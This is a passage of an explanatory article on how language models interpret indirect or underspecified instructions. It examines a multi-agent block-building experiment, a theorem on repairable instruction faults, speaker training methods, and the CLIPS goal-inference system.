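Qwen3-8B's written reasoning shows how this happens. The researchers cut it off at various points and made the model answer. The model gave the "not all" reading of "some" 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after the first 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and 1.1% after it finished reasoning. It tended to find the ordinary meaning early and then reject it as the reasoning continued.

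Thinking helped the same model when the meaning depended on context, raising its accuracy on one set of indirect answers to questions by 17.5 points. So more thinking may help a model see that a complaint about the cold is a request, but may also make it more likely to read "delete the drafts or the backups" as permission to delete both. Kou and colleagues tested statements, so applying their result to instructions is an extrapolation, but it is easy to check on a particular model.

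Prompting did little to undo the shift toward literal readings. An instruction tailored to the task raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the affected "some" and "or" items from 1.2% to 3.5%. Taking the answer from the first 128 tokens raised it to only 20.5%. A user who means "one or the other, not both" would do better to write that.

If the writer does want to guide the reasoning, asking for possible readings is safer than asking for an analysis in Grice's terms. The models in Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke's study were good at proposing such readings. A prompt could ask for two or three things the user might mean and how plausible each is. An application could then collect those estimates and do the arithmetic in ordinary code, as in the last row of the price table.

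Model size affects how much the writer must spell out. Describing relevance theory slightly lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score, and Gemma 3 27B missed the goal in 14 of 20 scenarios even with seven worked examples. But in Hota and Jokinen's study, the benefit of stating the user's purpose did not differ significantly between models, perhaps because it left them so little to infer. So with a small model, it makes sense to supply the conclusion about what the user wants when the application already has it. The strongest current models may need no advice on tests like Sato and colleagues', since Gemini-3.5-Flash already answers nearly all the older indirect requests correctly without any. Finding out whether advice still helps them with harder instructions requires a test, preferably one that includes some instructions the user means literally.

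A prompt that asks for pragmatic reasoning cannot supply a fact the model lacks. In all these tests, the model had the facts it needed from the story, the grid or general knowledge of what kettles cost. But suppose a user writes "Send the contract to Sam", and the address book lists two people called Sam. If nothing else distinguishes them, each has a 50% probability of being the one the user meant, and reasoning about why the user said "Sam" does not change that.

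A prompt can tell the model to look for the missing fact in earlier emails or to ask the user for it. If the writer of the prompt already knows the fact, the simplest remedy is to include it. The builders in Bila and colleagues' study worked for Literal Lisa without any warning about her. One sentence saying that the colours she leaves out often differ from the last one would have given them information they could not work out from Grice's maxims.

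## A block-building experiment with prompts and an exploration tool

A tool can sometimes give a model a fact it lacks, which advice in a prompt can't do. In a July 2026 study, revised that October, VanderHoeven and colleagues tried both on one task. They varied the advice they gave a model on how to interpret instructions, and in some games they also gave it a tool for trying out a move before making it. The task is harder than Bila and colleagues' block game because the instructions come from three speakers, each of whom knows only part of what the group has to build.

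### The puzzle

Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) introduced the puzzle as a game for people in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, to study how a group builds shared knowledge when its members start with different information. Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026) turned it into a simulator for language models in *CRAFT*, and the July study uses that simulator.

Three models, the *Directors*, instruct a fourth, the *Builder*, to build a target structure. The structure sits on a three-by-three grid of stacks, each up to three blocks high. Blocks come in five colours and two sizes. A small block fills one place, and a large one lies across two neighbouring stacks on the same layer. Each Director sees one side of the target, and the Builder sees none of it.

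| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far row | Directors 1 and 2 | Director 2 | Directors 2 and 3 |
| Middle row | Director 1 | Nobody | Director 3 |
| Near row | Director 1 | Nobody | Director 3 |

The seven visible stacks are always three high, which makes 21 places. The other two hold up to two blocks each. VanderHoeven and colleagues write at one point that Director 2 sees these inner stacks, but they leave them out of their list of that Director's cells and tell the Builder in its prompt that the stacks are invisible to everyone. If no Director can see the inner stacks, the Directors couldn't describe up to four of 25 places, and flawless communication would guarantee only 84% of a structure with all 25 filled.

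On each turn, the Directors who speak compare their side of the target with the current board, reason in private and then send a public message. The simulator also gives each Director a personality, such as cautious or sceptical, to vary the wording. If a Builder asks why a Director chose certain words, the reason may therefore be the Director's personality rather than anything about the blocks.

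The Builder then places one block, removes one or asks a question. A game lasts 20 turns. A structure that fills 23 places, with five large blocks filling two places each, takes 18 correct moves from an empty board, which leaves two spare turns. Every misplaced block adds at least two moves, one to place it and one to remove it, and a question also uses a turn.

Not every game starts from an empty board. The six starting boards differ in how much room they leave for improvement:

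| Starting board | Share of the target already built |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0% |
| Bottom layer complete | 33% to 39% |
| Bottom two layers complete | 67% to 72% |
| One Director's wall complete (three versions, one per Director) | 36% to 43% |

A team that starts with two layers can gain at most about 30 points, while one that starts from nothing could gain 100. The experiment uses 20 test structures and 40 games for each combination of models, prompt and tool, so the results for any single starting board come from few structures.

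### How an honest instruction can mislead

Suppose the target has a large orange block on the bottom layer, running from the far left corner along the left wall. Director 1 sees both halves and correctly calls it large. Director 2 sees only its end, which the simulator displays as size 1, and the Directors' prompt explains that size 1 means a small block. So Director 2 asks in good faith for a small orange block in the left corner. If the Builder complies, the move is legal because the corner is empty and the block fits, but it puts a small block where the target has a large one.

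The pragmatic listener in the three-object game would not catch this mistake, because it infers which object a well-informed speaker meant, and Director 2 does mean a small block. To catch it, the Builder has to consider what Director 2 can see from that side or compare the message with Director 1's.

Even the meaning of "left" depends on the speaker. Directors 1 and 2 use it to mean the far left corner, and Director 3 uses it to mean the far right corner. The Builder's prompt explains this convention, so the difficulty is in applying it.

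### What the three prompts ask for

VanderHoeven and colleagues kept the simulator's standard Builder prompt and added a short passage for two of the three conditions.

| Condition | Added passage |
|---|---|
| Base prompt | None |
| Literal prompt | Take each message at face value, use only its meaning and prior beliefs, and disregard what the Director intends |
| Pragmatic prompt | Infer what you can. Decide which Director was most informative, whether anything is false or misleading, whether the talk is appropriate and focused on the task, and whether any words are unclear |

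The base prompt adds no advice to the standard text, but that text is already far from neutral. It tells the Builder to adopt the speaker's point of view, to do first whatever two or more Directors agree on, and to choose the most specific instruction if all three disagree. It also says to work out the layer from the board and "never trust director-specified layers". A Builder with the literal prompt is told to take messages at face value as well, so it can't fully obey both instructions. The three conditions therefore differ less than their names suggest.

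One worked example in the standard prompt is also labelled as correct but breaks the prompt's own rules in two ways. It lays a large block across two stacks of different heights, and it includes an inner stack. Some of the Builder's errors could come from imitating this example, regardless of the added passage.

The pragmatic prompt's four questions correspond to Grice's maxims of Quantity, Quality, Relation and Manner. They cover only noticing a breach, whereas Grice's listener also works out what the speaker meant by it. Sato and colleagues' prompts included that second step. In this prompt, only the opening words, "Infer what you can", allow for it.

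The prompt is even further from the Rational Speech Act model. None of its four questions is about what else the Director could have said, and it instructs the Builder to check whether the speakers are cooperative instead of assuming they are. The prompt is best described as an audit of the speakers that helps the Builder decide whose message to act on.

An audit may well suit this task, because with three partly informed speakers, choosing the right message could matter more than interpreting any one message in depth. But a gain from this prompt would be weak evidence that the model had reasoned about why a speaker chose certain words. The researchers also wrote two alternative wordings of each added passage. One of the pragmatic versions mentions "context, intent, and shared knowledge", but its four questions are again about the quality of the messages.

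### How the exploration tool works

The tool lets the Builder simulate a move without changing the board. Nath and colleagues print the instructions that come with it, which amount to this procedure:

1. The Builder turns each Director's instruction into a concrete move, "directly and literally", and simulates it once.
2. The tool reports whether the move is legal and gives a value called "progress".
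3. If a move is illegal, the Builder may change only the detail that the tool's hint points to, and try once more.
4. The Builder submits the simulated move with the most progress, and may not invent a new one at that stage.

For removals, the tool also attaches a true-or-false label, "structurePlacement". The Builder must not remove a block when the label is false, even if no other legal move turned up. It has to ask a question instead, but it must not ask just because the Directors disagree.

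The progress value almost certainly comes from comparing the board with the hidden target. VanderHoeven and colleagues say the tool estimates how a move affects completion, and both papers define completion and overall progress by comparing the board with the target. The simulator has access to the target. In the original CRAFT benchmark, which did not use the tool, the simulator used the target to compute up to five helpful moves each turn and offered them to the Builder. The rule about removals also suggests such a comparison, since forbidding a legal removal makes sense mainly when the block is already in the right place. This is an inference from definitions and prompts, so anyone who reuses the tool should check it against CRAFT's published code.

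If the inference is right, the tool gives the Builder information about the goal as well as helping it interpret instructions. For example, Director 1 has called the orange block in the corner large and Director 2 has called it small, and the Builder can't tell which is right. It simulates both. Only the large block increases completion, so the Builder can choose it without reasoning about what either Director can see. In the block game with Pia and Lisa, this would be like letting the builder glance at the speaker's plan.

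With unlimited simulations, the Builder could try every possible move and keep the best without reading the Directors' messages. An empty board allows only 105 moves, 45 with a small block (five colours in nine positions) and 60 with a large one (five colours across twelve pairs of neighbouring stacks). The cap on simulations and the rule that candidates must come from the Directors' instructions prevent this, but each permitted simulation still reveals a little about the target.

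The tool also makes the prompt conditions less distinct. A Builder with the pragmatic prompt is told to infer what it can and identify the most informative Director, but it is also told to simulate the instructions literally, and the progress values then determine its choice. A Builder with the literal prompt no longer relies on the words alone, because in the end it chooses whichever reading brings the structure closer to completion.

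### Scoring a board by hand

The main measure is *completion*:

completion = places with exactly the right block / places filled in the target

Colour, size, stack and layer must all match. The completion gain is the change in completion since the start of the game, in percentage points. Each correctly filled place adds 4 to 5 points, and a correct large block adds twice that.

Two more lenient measures ignore the order of blocks within a stack. For each stack *c*, let A(c) be the set of block types on the board and B(c) the set in the target. Then

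overlap = Σ |A(c) ∩ B(c)| / Σ |A(c) ∪ B(c)|

position accuracy = stacks where A(c) = B(c) / all stacks

*Overall progress* is the plain average of completion, overlap and position accuracy.

The next table applies them to a small board with only three stacks, along Director 1's wall. The large orange block in the target lies across the far and middle stacks. Blocks are listed from the bottom up.

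| Stack | Target | Board | Right places | Types in both | Types in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Large orange, small blue | Small orange, small blue | 1 of 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Middle | Large orange, small green | Small green | 0 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Near | Small red, small yellow | Small yellow, small red | 0 of 2 | 2 | 2 |

All five blocks were placed legally, but only the blue one counts towards completion, which is 1/6, or 17%. Overlap is 4/7, or 57%, and position accuracy is 1/3, or 33%, because the near stack has the right blocks in the wrong order. Overall progress is 36%.

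To repair the orange mistake, the Builder needs six moves: remove the blue, orange and green blocks, place the large orange one, and put the blue and green ones back. Removing the blue block lowers completion from 17% to zero. Adding a second small green block to the middle stack would raise completion to 33%, since the target has a small green block on that layer, but it would cover the mistake and make the repair longer. If one Director asks the Builder to remove the blue block and another asks it to add the green one, a Builder that chooses the move that raises completion most will add the green one.

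So the tool can correctly identify a good next move that still hurts the game overall. Nath and colleagues similarly warn that their suggested moves guarantee progress from the current board but may not be on the best route to the target. Removals are at a particular disadvantage because taking a block away can at best leave completion unchanged.

VanderHoeven and colleagues also score individual moves for correctness from 0 to 6. This separates the quality of a move from the state of the board, which may reflect errors made many turns earlier. Across all their experiments, about a quarter of moves scored above 5, whether the Builder was GPT-4.1-mini (24.7%) or the newer GPT-5.4-mini (25.8%). Nearly half scored between 3 and 4. The newer model differed mainly in making fewer very bad moves, and 9% of its moves scored 1 or less, compared with 23% for the older model.

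### How well models do when nothing is hidden

To find out how hard the building itself is, VanderHoeven and colleagues ran two conditions without private views. In one, a single Builder worked without Directors and had all the views and a list of suggested legal moves. In the other, three Directors and a Builder worked as a team and shared all the views.

| Model | Single Builder, gain | Single Builder, final completion | Team with shared views, gain | Team with shared views, final completion |
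|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62.4 points | 92.2% | 10.1 points | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.5 points | 93.4% | 16.1 points | 45.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 62.9 points | 92.7% | 12.8 points | 42.6% |

The boards were about 30% complete at the start (the final figures minus the gains), so the largest possible average gain was about 70 percentage points. The single Builder achieved roughly nine tenths of that, and the teams achieved between a seventh and a quarter. The differences between the three models' teams are within the margin of error, so there is no sign that the newest model, GPT-5.6-Luna, is better at this kind of teamwork.

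These small models can therefore do the building. Missing information doesn't explain the teams' poor results either, because every member could see the whole target. The problem arises when the decision about the next block has to pass through messages from three Directors. With private views, teams gained less than 9 points on average under every prompt, with or without the tool. Moving from one Builder to a team thus reduces the gain by about 50 points, and hiding the views reduces it by a few more.

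Unclear language is unlikely to account for all 50. The single Builder's suggested moves made its job easier, which may explain part of the gap. The teams also had to agree on what to do next, and three correct instructions can call for different moves when only one can be made. A Builder that can see the target might do better to ignore the Directors, but it is prompted to carry out their instructions.

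The CRAFT benchmark offers some evidence about which part of the communication matters. Nath and colleagues tested 15 models as Directors with private views, used GPT-4o-mini as the Builder, and had a language model grade the messages. The proprietary models' individual messages scored higher on average than the open-weight models' (0.64 against 0.50), but their teams made less overall progress (39% against 53%). Progress correlated (0.67) with a separate grade for whether the Directors' messages *together* were enough to identify a good move. With only 15 models and an automatic grader, these results are suggestive at most.

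One game shows how a team gets stuck. Two Directors, both played by Qwen-32B, asked the Builder to remove an orange block from the bottom layer. The block was on the middle layer, with nothing on top of it, but the Builder tried the bottom layer and the simulator rejected the move. The third Director could not see that part of the structure from its side, so it did not correct the others. The two Directors kept making the same request, and the Builder kept trying it, until three turns had passed. Throughout, the Builder's prompt included a list of helpful placements, next to the rule that it should first do whatever two Directors agree on.

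## Which faulty instructions a better listener can repair

The Builder in that game could have repaired the Directors' mistake, because the board showed which orange block they meant. But a Builder can't detect every mistake from the board. Suppose a Director misreads its own view and asks for a green block where the target has a yellow one. If no other Director can see that place, a Builder without the exploration tool has no reason to doubt the colour. VanderHoeven and colleagues propose a theorem to separate the faults a more capable listener can repair from those no listener can.

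### Admissible and recoverable instructions

The theorem treats an instruction as a set of simple statements about the target, such as "the far left corner has a red block on the bottom layer". In slightly simplified notation:

- *U* is the set of statements the instruction makes.
- *D* is the set of statements that are true of the speaker's private view.
- *W* is the set of statements that the current board already settles.
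- *R* is what the speaker still has to convey: the statements in *D* that the board doesn't show yet and that earlier messages left out.

An instruction is *admissible* if everything in it is true of the speaker's view and at least one part of it is new:

U ⊆ D and U ⊄ W

Its *recoverability* is a ratio between 0 and 1, where the bars mean "the number of statements in":

recoverability = |U ∩ D| / |U ∪ R|

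Suppose a Director has three facts left to convey and states two of them. Both are true, so the numerator is 2. The denominator counts every fact the Director stated or still had to convey, which is 3, so the instruction scores 2/3.

| What the Director says | Recoverability | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|
| All three facts | 3/3 | Yes |
| Two of the facts | 2/3 | Yes |
| All three facts and a false one | 3/4 | No |
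| Two of the facts, and two that the board already shows | 4/5 | Yes |

Admissibility covers the maxims of Quality and Relation, and recoverability covers Quantity and Manner. VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that no listener can repair an inadmissible instruction, and that any correct move that follows from one is luck. But they argue that a capable listener can pick out the accurate part of an instruction with low recoverability and so bring its own ratio close to 1.

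### Problems with the theorem

By the proof's definitions, padding and ambiguity are beyond repair whenever they do any harm, so the split between hopeless and repairable faults doesn't hold. The proof defines padding as adding statements that are not true of the speaker's view, as in the third row of the table, and any such statement also makes the instruction inadmissible. The proof counts every reading of an ambiguous instruction as part of *U*, so ambiguity lowers the ratio only if some reading is false of the speaker's view, which again makes the instruction inadmissible.

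The remaining fault is omission, which a listener can't repair just by understanding the words better. If an instruction contains only two of three facts, the third has to come from somewhere else, such as the habit of repeating the last colour, which makes Pragmatic Pia easy to work for. The theorem has no term for this kind of knowledge.

A looser condition, which would remove part of the difficulty, is that an instruction is admissible if at least one statement in it is both true of the speaker's view and new. VanderHoeven and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they describe the hopeless case as content that "never targeted" the speaker's view. The looser condition also suits their simulator better. The standard prompt tells the Builder to distrust the layers that Directors name and to work them out from the board, so the designers evidently expect the Builder to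 repair some false details.

Recoverability also gives low scores to good instructions. If a Director's wall has nine small blocks and each block counts as one statement, a perfect instruction for one block on an empty board scores only 1/9. The next scores 1/8, and only the ninth scores 1, although all nine are equally clear. The Director could score 1 immediately by listing the whole wall, but the Builder can place only one block per turn and would have to choose among nine. Rewarding such a list conflicts with VanderHoeven and colleagues' assumption elsewhere that an instruction should lead to one move, which is why they count colour words as a sign of padding. Recoverability would measure whether an instruction is informative enough only if *R* contained just what the Builder needs for its next move.

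In the last row of the table, repeating two facts already visible on the board raises the score from 2/3 to 4/5, even though this doesn't supply the missing fact.

A second version of the argument uses uncertainty instead of counting statements. A usable instruction must change the listener's beliefs and leave it less uncertain about the goal, and the proof is meant to show that breaking any maxim prevents one or the other. But an ambiguous instruction can meet both requirements. If four colours are equally likely and the instruction narrows them to two, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1. A false instruction from a trusted speaker can also reduce uncertainty, by making the listener confident of the wrong block. The researchers partly concede the point about ambiguity when they later write that an ambiguous instruction may reduce uncertainty but is not guaranteed to.

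A listener can repair a faulty instruction if the board, the rules, another speaker or a reliable habit supplies the correct information.

### What each fault does to the Builder's moves

VanderHoeven and colleagues also looked for breaches of each maxim in their games where the Builder had the pragmatic prompt and the exploration tool. The table compares two Builders. A move counts as successful if the simulator accepts it, even if it places the wrong block.

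| Fault | How the researchers identified it | GPT-4.1-mini Builder | GPT-5.4-mini Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance (Relation) | A Director whose wall is already complete gives an instruction anyway | Successful moves fall from 73.1% to 48.1% | Successful moves fall from 82.1% to 65.1% |
| Double instructions (Manner) | The same Director gives two instructions in one turn | Successful removals go from 100% to 98.1% | Successful removals go from 98.7% to 98.9% |
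| Inaccuracy (Quality) | A language model checks the block, size and layer against the Director's view | Correlation between correct details and the move's score: 0.062 | Same correlation: 0.068 |
| Too much or too little (Quantity) | Length of the message | Correlation between length and the move's score: −0.008 | Same correlation: −0.008 |

These numbers are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the maxims by importance. The researchers compared turns that already contained a fault with turns that didn't, instead of inserting faults themselves, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

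#### Irrelevant instructions

Irrelevance has the largest effect, but for GPT-4.1-mini the headline figure overstates it. Success fell by 25 points for all moves together, yet by only 18 for placements and 13 for removals. The explanation is that removals fail more often than placements and were more common on turns with an irrelevant instruction. The percentages imply that they made up about 70% of moves on those turns, against about 42% on other turns. If placements and removals were equally common throughout, the drop would be about 15 points. The same calculation gives about 18 points for GPT-5.4-mini, so there is no sign that the stronger Builder copes better with this fault. (The comparison rests on five Director models, so it can't detect a small difference.)

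When a Director asks for a change to a wall that already matches its view, that view contradicts the instruction. The instruction is then false in the theorem's terms, so it is also doubtful that the fault is irrelevance.

Irrelevant material alone often does little harm. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to four-step logic problems. Most of the open-weight models tested remained stable with 32 added rules, and three answered every problem correctly with 128. Those problems still included all the rules the model needed, whereas a Director whose wall is finished may have nothing useful to add. Irrelevant material is also harder to ignore when it resembles the task, and a request to change a finished wall looks just like a request to change an unfinished one. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), reasoning models became less accurate and reasoned for longer as the distracting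 text became more similar to the question.

#### Ambiguity, omission and contradiction

The test of Manner could hardly have found an effect, because nearly all the removals succeeded with or without a double instruction. The 0-to-6 correctness scores leave more room for a difference, but they also differed little. Moves by GPT-4.1-mini averaged 4.67 without double instructions and 4.47 with them, and moves by GPT-5.4-mini averaged 4.45 and 4.50. However, a Director who gives two clear instructions offers the Builder a choice in which both options may be right, which is different from giving an ambiguous instruction.

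Evidence on real ambiguity has to come from other tasks. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 introduce faults into descriptions of short programming tasks, and five researchers checked the altered descriptions. Several models then wrote programs from them. The table shows the share of programs that passed the original tests on HumanEval, one of the two benchmarks used.

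| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.3% | 56.1% | 54.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |

Contradictions lowered scores far more than any other fault on this benchmark, because the tests accept only the original requirement and a program can't satisfy two incompatible ones, however skilled the model. Yet when Larbi and colleagues asked the models to name the fault in a description, most of them found contradictions the easiest to recognise, so a model can spot a fault without being able to repair it. The larger Qwen model did better overall, but it lost at least as many points to each fault as the smaller one did.

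These models are old, and on the second benchmark GPT-4 did slightly worse with incomplete descriptions than with ambiguous ones. *AM-Bench*, which is newer, also suggests that omission does more harm. Across five 2026 models, each run with four sets of agent software, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the constraints. When the constraints were unclear or missing, task completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. An agent that isn't told about a rule can finish the task without any sign that something was wrong. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* likewise concludes that underspecified instructions mainly make agents guess rather than fail.

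#### Accuracy and length

More accurate descriptions led to better moves, but only slightly. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in how the moves rank. Both correlations in the table are statistically significant, so the effect probably exists, but significance doesn't measure its size. The effect was clearest for messages with no correct details, with correlations of −0.10 and −0.12.

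One likely reason is that the Builder can ignore a bad message and follow another Director's instead, especially when it can test moves with the exploration tool. An accurate message may also describe a block that the Builder can't place yet because nothing supports it.

Message length had no overall relation to correctness. With the GPT-4.1-mini Builder, longer messages failed slightly less often (a correlation of −0.074), the opposite of what we would expect if the extra words were padding. VanderHoeven and colleagues accept that length is a poor measure of informativeness. A short message can contain everything the Builder needs, including details that a longer one omits, such as the colour.

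### What a stronger Builder gains

If better listening could repair most faults, a stronger Builder should make fully correct moves more often. The next table shows the distribution of correctness scores across all experiments.

| Correctness score | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 23.0% | 9.0% | −14.0 |
| 2–3 | 2.9% | 9.4% | +6.5 |
| 3–4 | 45.7% | 49.1% | +3.4 |
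| 4–5 | 3.7% | 6.8% | +3.0 |
| 5–6 | 24.7% | 25.8% | +1.1 |

The lowest band contains illegal moves and requests for clarification. GPT-5.4-mini's share in this band is 14 points lower, but its share in the highest band is only about one point higher. Nearly half of the 14 points shift to the band between 2 and 3, where the move is legal but otherwise mostly wrong.

VanderHoeven and colleagues take this as support for their theorem, because the stronger Builder gets a valid move out of more instructions but can't get a correct move out of an instruction that doesn't contain one. This is plausible because the Builder has the rules and the board. A better model can use them to work out that a block needs support or that a Director has named the wrong layer, but not which colour a Director sees. Both models can make correct moves, since they complete more than 90% of the structure when they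 can see the target themselves and choose from suggested moves.

However, the scoring also limits the Builder, because one of the six points depends on whether the Directors agree about the move. Even a perfect move scores no more than 5 when they disagree. Of the two Builders, only GPT-4.1-mini worked with the Llama models, which were weak Directors, and this may explain some of its illegal moves. The table is therefore consistent with a limit on listening but can't show how much of the limit comes from the instructions.

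### Training the speaker instead

If the information has to come from the speaker, it makes sense to improve the speaker. VanderHoeven and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to be better Directors. They first ran 200 games in which GPT-4.1-mini played every role and the Builder had the exploration tool. From these they took 6,201 pairs of messages, each consisting of the message the Builder acted on and another from the same turn. They used three training methods:

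- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the messages the Builder acted on.
- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) makes the preferred message in each pair more likely relative to the other one, while keeping the model close to its starting point.
- *Identity preference optimization* (IPO) uses the same pairs but aims for a fixed gap between the two messages, so that training doesn't push the preference to an extreme.

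DPO and IPO both started from the SFT model. Training made Qwen3.5-9B's descriptions much more accurate. The table shows the share of details that two judge models marked correct in a sample of ten games.

| Director | All details, GPT-4.1-mini judge | All details, GPT-5.4-mini judge | Layer only, GPT-4.1-mini judge | Layer only, GPT-5.4-mini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.5% | 54.0% | 33.9% | 22.7% |
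| SFT | 84.6% | 76.8% | 74.2% | 47.4% |
| DPO | 88.0% | 75.1% | 74.6% | 42.9% |
| IPO | 95.5% | 78.9% | 89.6% | 48.9% |

Both judges found a large improvement, but they differed on how often the layer was correct. GPT-4.1-mini, which had also written the training messages, marked 90% of the IPO Director's layers as correct, while GPT-5.4-mini marked only 49%. Llama's descriptions improved less, and GPT-4.1-mini never marked more than 10% of Llama's layers as correct.

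Better descriptions did not reliably produce better structures. SFT often made completion slightly worse. DPO recovered the loss in some conditions, mainly when the Builder had the literal or pragmatic prompt, but the researchers call its gains "fragile". Llama with IPO repeatedly generated instructions to add and remove the same few blocks. With the GPT-5.4-mini Builder, most differences were within the margin of error. The effects were larger with GPT-4.1-mini, perhaps because the Directors had learned to write like that model in training.

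Nath and colleagues found a possible reason why better individual messages went with less progress in the original CRAFT benchmark. Directors that made the most use of what only they could see tended to ask for more removals than the board required. Insisting on a removal can waste a turn even when the Director is right that the block is wrong. Across the 15 models, excess removal requests accounted for 61% of the variation in progress.

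The training pairs have a more basic weakness, because a message counts as preferred if the Builder acted on it. When three Directors give correct instructions for three different blocks, the Builder can follow only one, and training treats the other two as bad examples. Training can also treat bad messages as good examples. The training games that began with two complete layers lost 4.9 points of completion on average, but the messages the Builder followed in them still counted as preferred.

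Training a speaker works better when the reward depends on whether the listener understood. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) also used IPO, on games in which a model describes one of four pictures. The preferred message was the shortest one that led a simulated listener to pick the right picture. With human listeners and photographs, the trained model's messages became up to 41% shorter during a game, while success rose by about 15%. When training rewarded success alone, messages grew longer during the game, and when it rewarded brevity alone, listeners understood less.

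In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) rewarded a speaker for messages that led a simulated listener's eyes to the right part of an image. The average message fell from 15.4 words to as few as 4.0, and success with human listeners rose from 75.2% to as much as 80.0%. Speakers trained with listeners that did not simulate gaze reached 86%, but their messages grew to as many as 24.4 words.

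In both tasks, one speaker describes one target, so it is easy to tell whether a message worked. In the block game, a move may result from several messages, and whether the move was good may become clear only when a later block doesn't fit. VanderHoeven and colleagues considered rewarding Directors for progress but judged that signal too delayed and sparse, and they left designing a reward for each message to future work.

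## Separate inference, look-ups and questions as aids to the listener

When a person rather than a model gives the instructions, developers can't train the speaker, but they can give the model that receives the instructions more help than a prompt provides. The kind of help it needs depends on where the missing information is.

| Where the missing information is | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
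| In what the user has said and done | A partner says "Unlock the red door" while walking towards one of two red doors | Inference about the partner's goal |
| In something the model can read | A user orders the items on a checklist, and the shopping cart already contains other things | A look-up before the order |
| Only in the user's head | A user asks for a "reasonable" flight and gives no budget | A question |

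### Inference outside the model

A developer can build the pragmatic listener of the RSA model as a separate program. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) did this for directions through a virtual building. One neural network proposed routes, and another estimated how likely a speaker would be to give these directions for each route. Given "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects", the first network alone went on as far as a sofa. The combined system stopped earlier, because a speaker who wanted the sofa would probably have said "go to the sofa". Adding the second network improved the listener's accuracy in most of the four settings tested, by up to 10%. This method can't help if the first network doesn't propose the right route.

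Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, also use what the speaker does as evidence. Their system, CLIPS, helps a partner reach one of several gems on a grid of keys and locked doors, much like the puzzle in Saad and colleagues' study. It works in four steps:

1. For each gem, a planning program works out what the partner and the helper would each do to get there cheaply.
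2. A model of the speaker picks a few notable steps from that plan, such as unlocking a door, and turns them into a formal command. A language model estimates how likely the partner's actual sentence is as a wording of that command.
3. Bayes' rule combines the partner's movements and sentence into a probability for each gem.
4. The helper takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the gems according to their probabilities.

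Write *g* for the goal, *a* for the partner's movements, *u* for the sentence and *c* for a command. The third step is then

P(g | a, u) ∝ P(g) × P(a | g) × Σ P(c | g) × P(u | c)

where the sum runs over every command that could have produced the sentence. The language model never has to decide what the partner wants. It only judges how people word commands, and the planner deals with the maze.

The helper leaves its own movements out of *a*. Otherwise it would treat its own standing still as part of the partner's plan and conclude that the partner wants a gem that requires no help.

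#### An example with two goals

Suppose the partner says, "Can you unlock the red door?" There are two red doors, and the helper has one red key, which works once. The partner wants either the blue gem or the green gem, and the two are equally likely at the start.

If the partner wants the blue gem, only a red door needs mentioning, so the speaker model assigns probability 1 to mentioning it. If the partner wants the green gem, the helper must also fetch a yellow key, and the speaker model assigns probability 1/3 each to mentioning only the door, only the key, or both. Suppose the language model gives this sentence a probability of 0.03 as a wording of the door command and almost none as a wording of the others. The sentence then has a probability of 0.03 if the goal is blue and 0.01 if it is green. But the partner has been walking in a direction that is twice as likely if the goal is green.

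| | Blue gem | Green gem |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the partner's movements | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the sentence | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The west door opens a short route to the blue gem, while the east door leads to both gems. The next table shows how many moves the pair would still need.

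| Helper's action | If the goal is blue | If the goal is green | Expected moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the west door | 10 | 30 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 |
| Unlock the east door | 14 | 12 | 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 12 = 13.2 |

The helper unlocks the east door, even though the partner probably wants the blue gem and the west door is quicker for that goal. The west door becomes the better choice only when the probability of the blue gem exceeds 82%. A helper that picked the best door for the most likely goal would need 18 moves on average, while a literal listener that chose a door at random would need only 15.6. Pragmatic inference can therefore do harm if the listener treats its best guess as certain.

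#### How well it worked

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles and compared it with 100 people, versions of CLIPS that used only part of the evidence, and literal listeners. The literal listener in the table followed the instruction in the quickest way it could.

| Listener | Probability given to the true goal | Right helping actions found | Length of the joint plan (CLIPS = 1) |
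|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 85% | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 83% | 1.26 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 40% | 1.68 |
| Literal listener | – | 54% | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 26% | – |

The instruction was much more informative than the movements, but CLIPS did best when it used both. It could also complete a request that asked for too little. In one puzzle, the partner asked for a red key but needed two to reach the gem, and CLIPS fetched both. In one of 25 household tasks, the partner sets out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the helper has to work out how many to bring. Across all 25 tasks, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from the instructions alone.

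The comparison with GPT-4V doesn't show that current models need this kind of support, because GPT-4V is old, saw only the last frame of each scene, and may have failed at spatial reasoning. GPT-4o later identified the goal in most of Saad and colleagues' scenarios.

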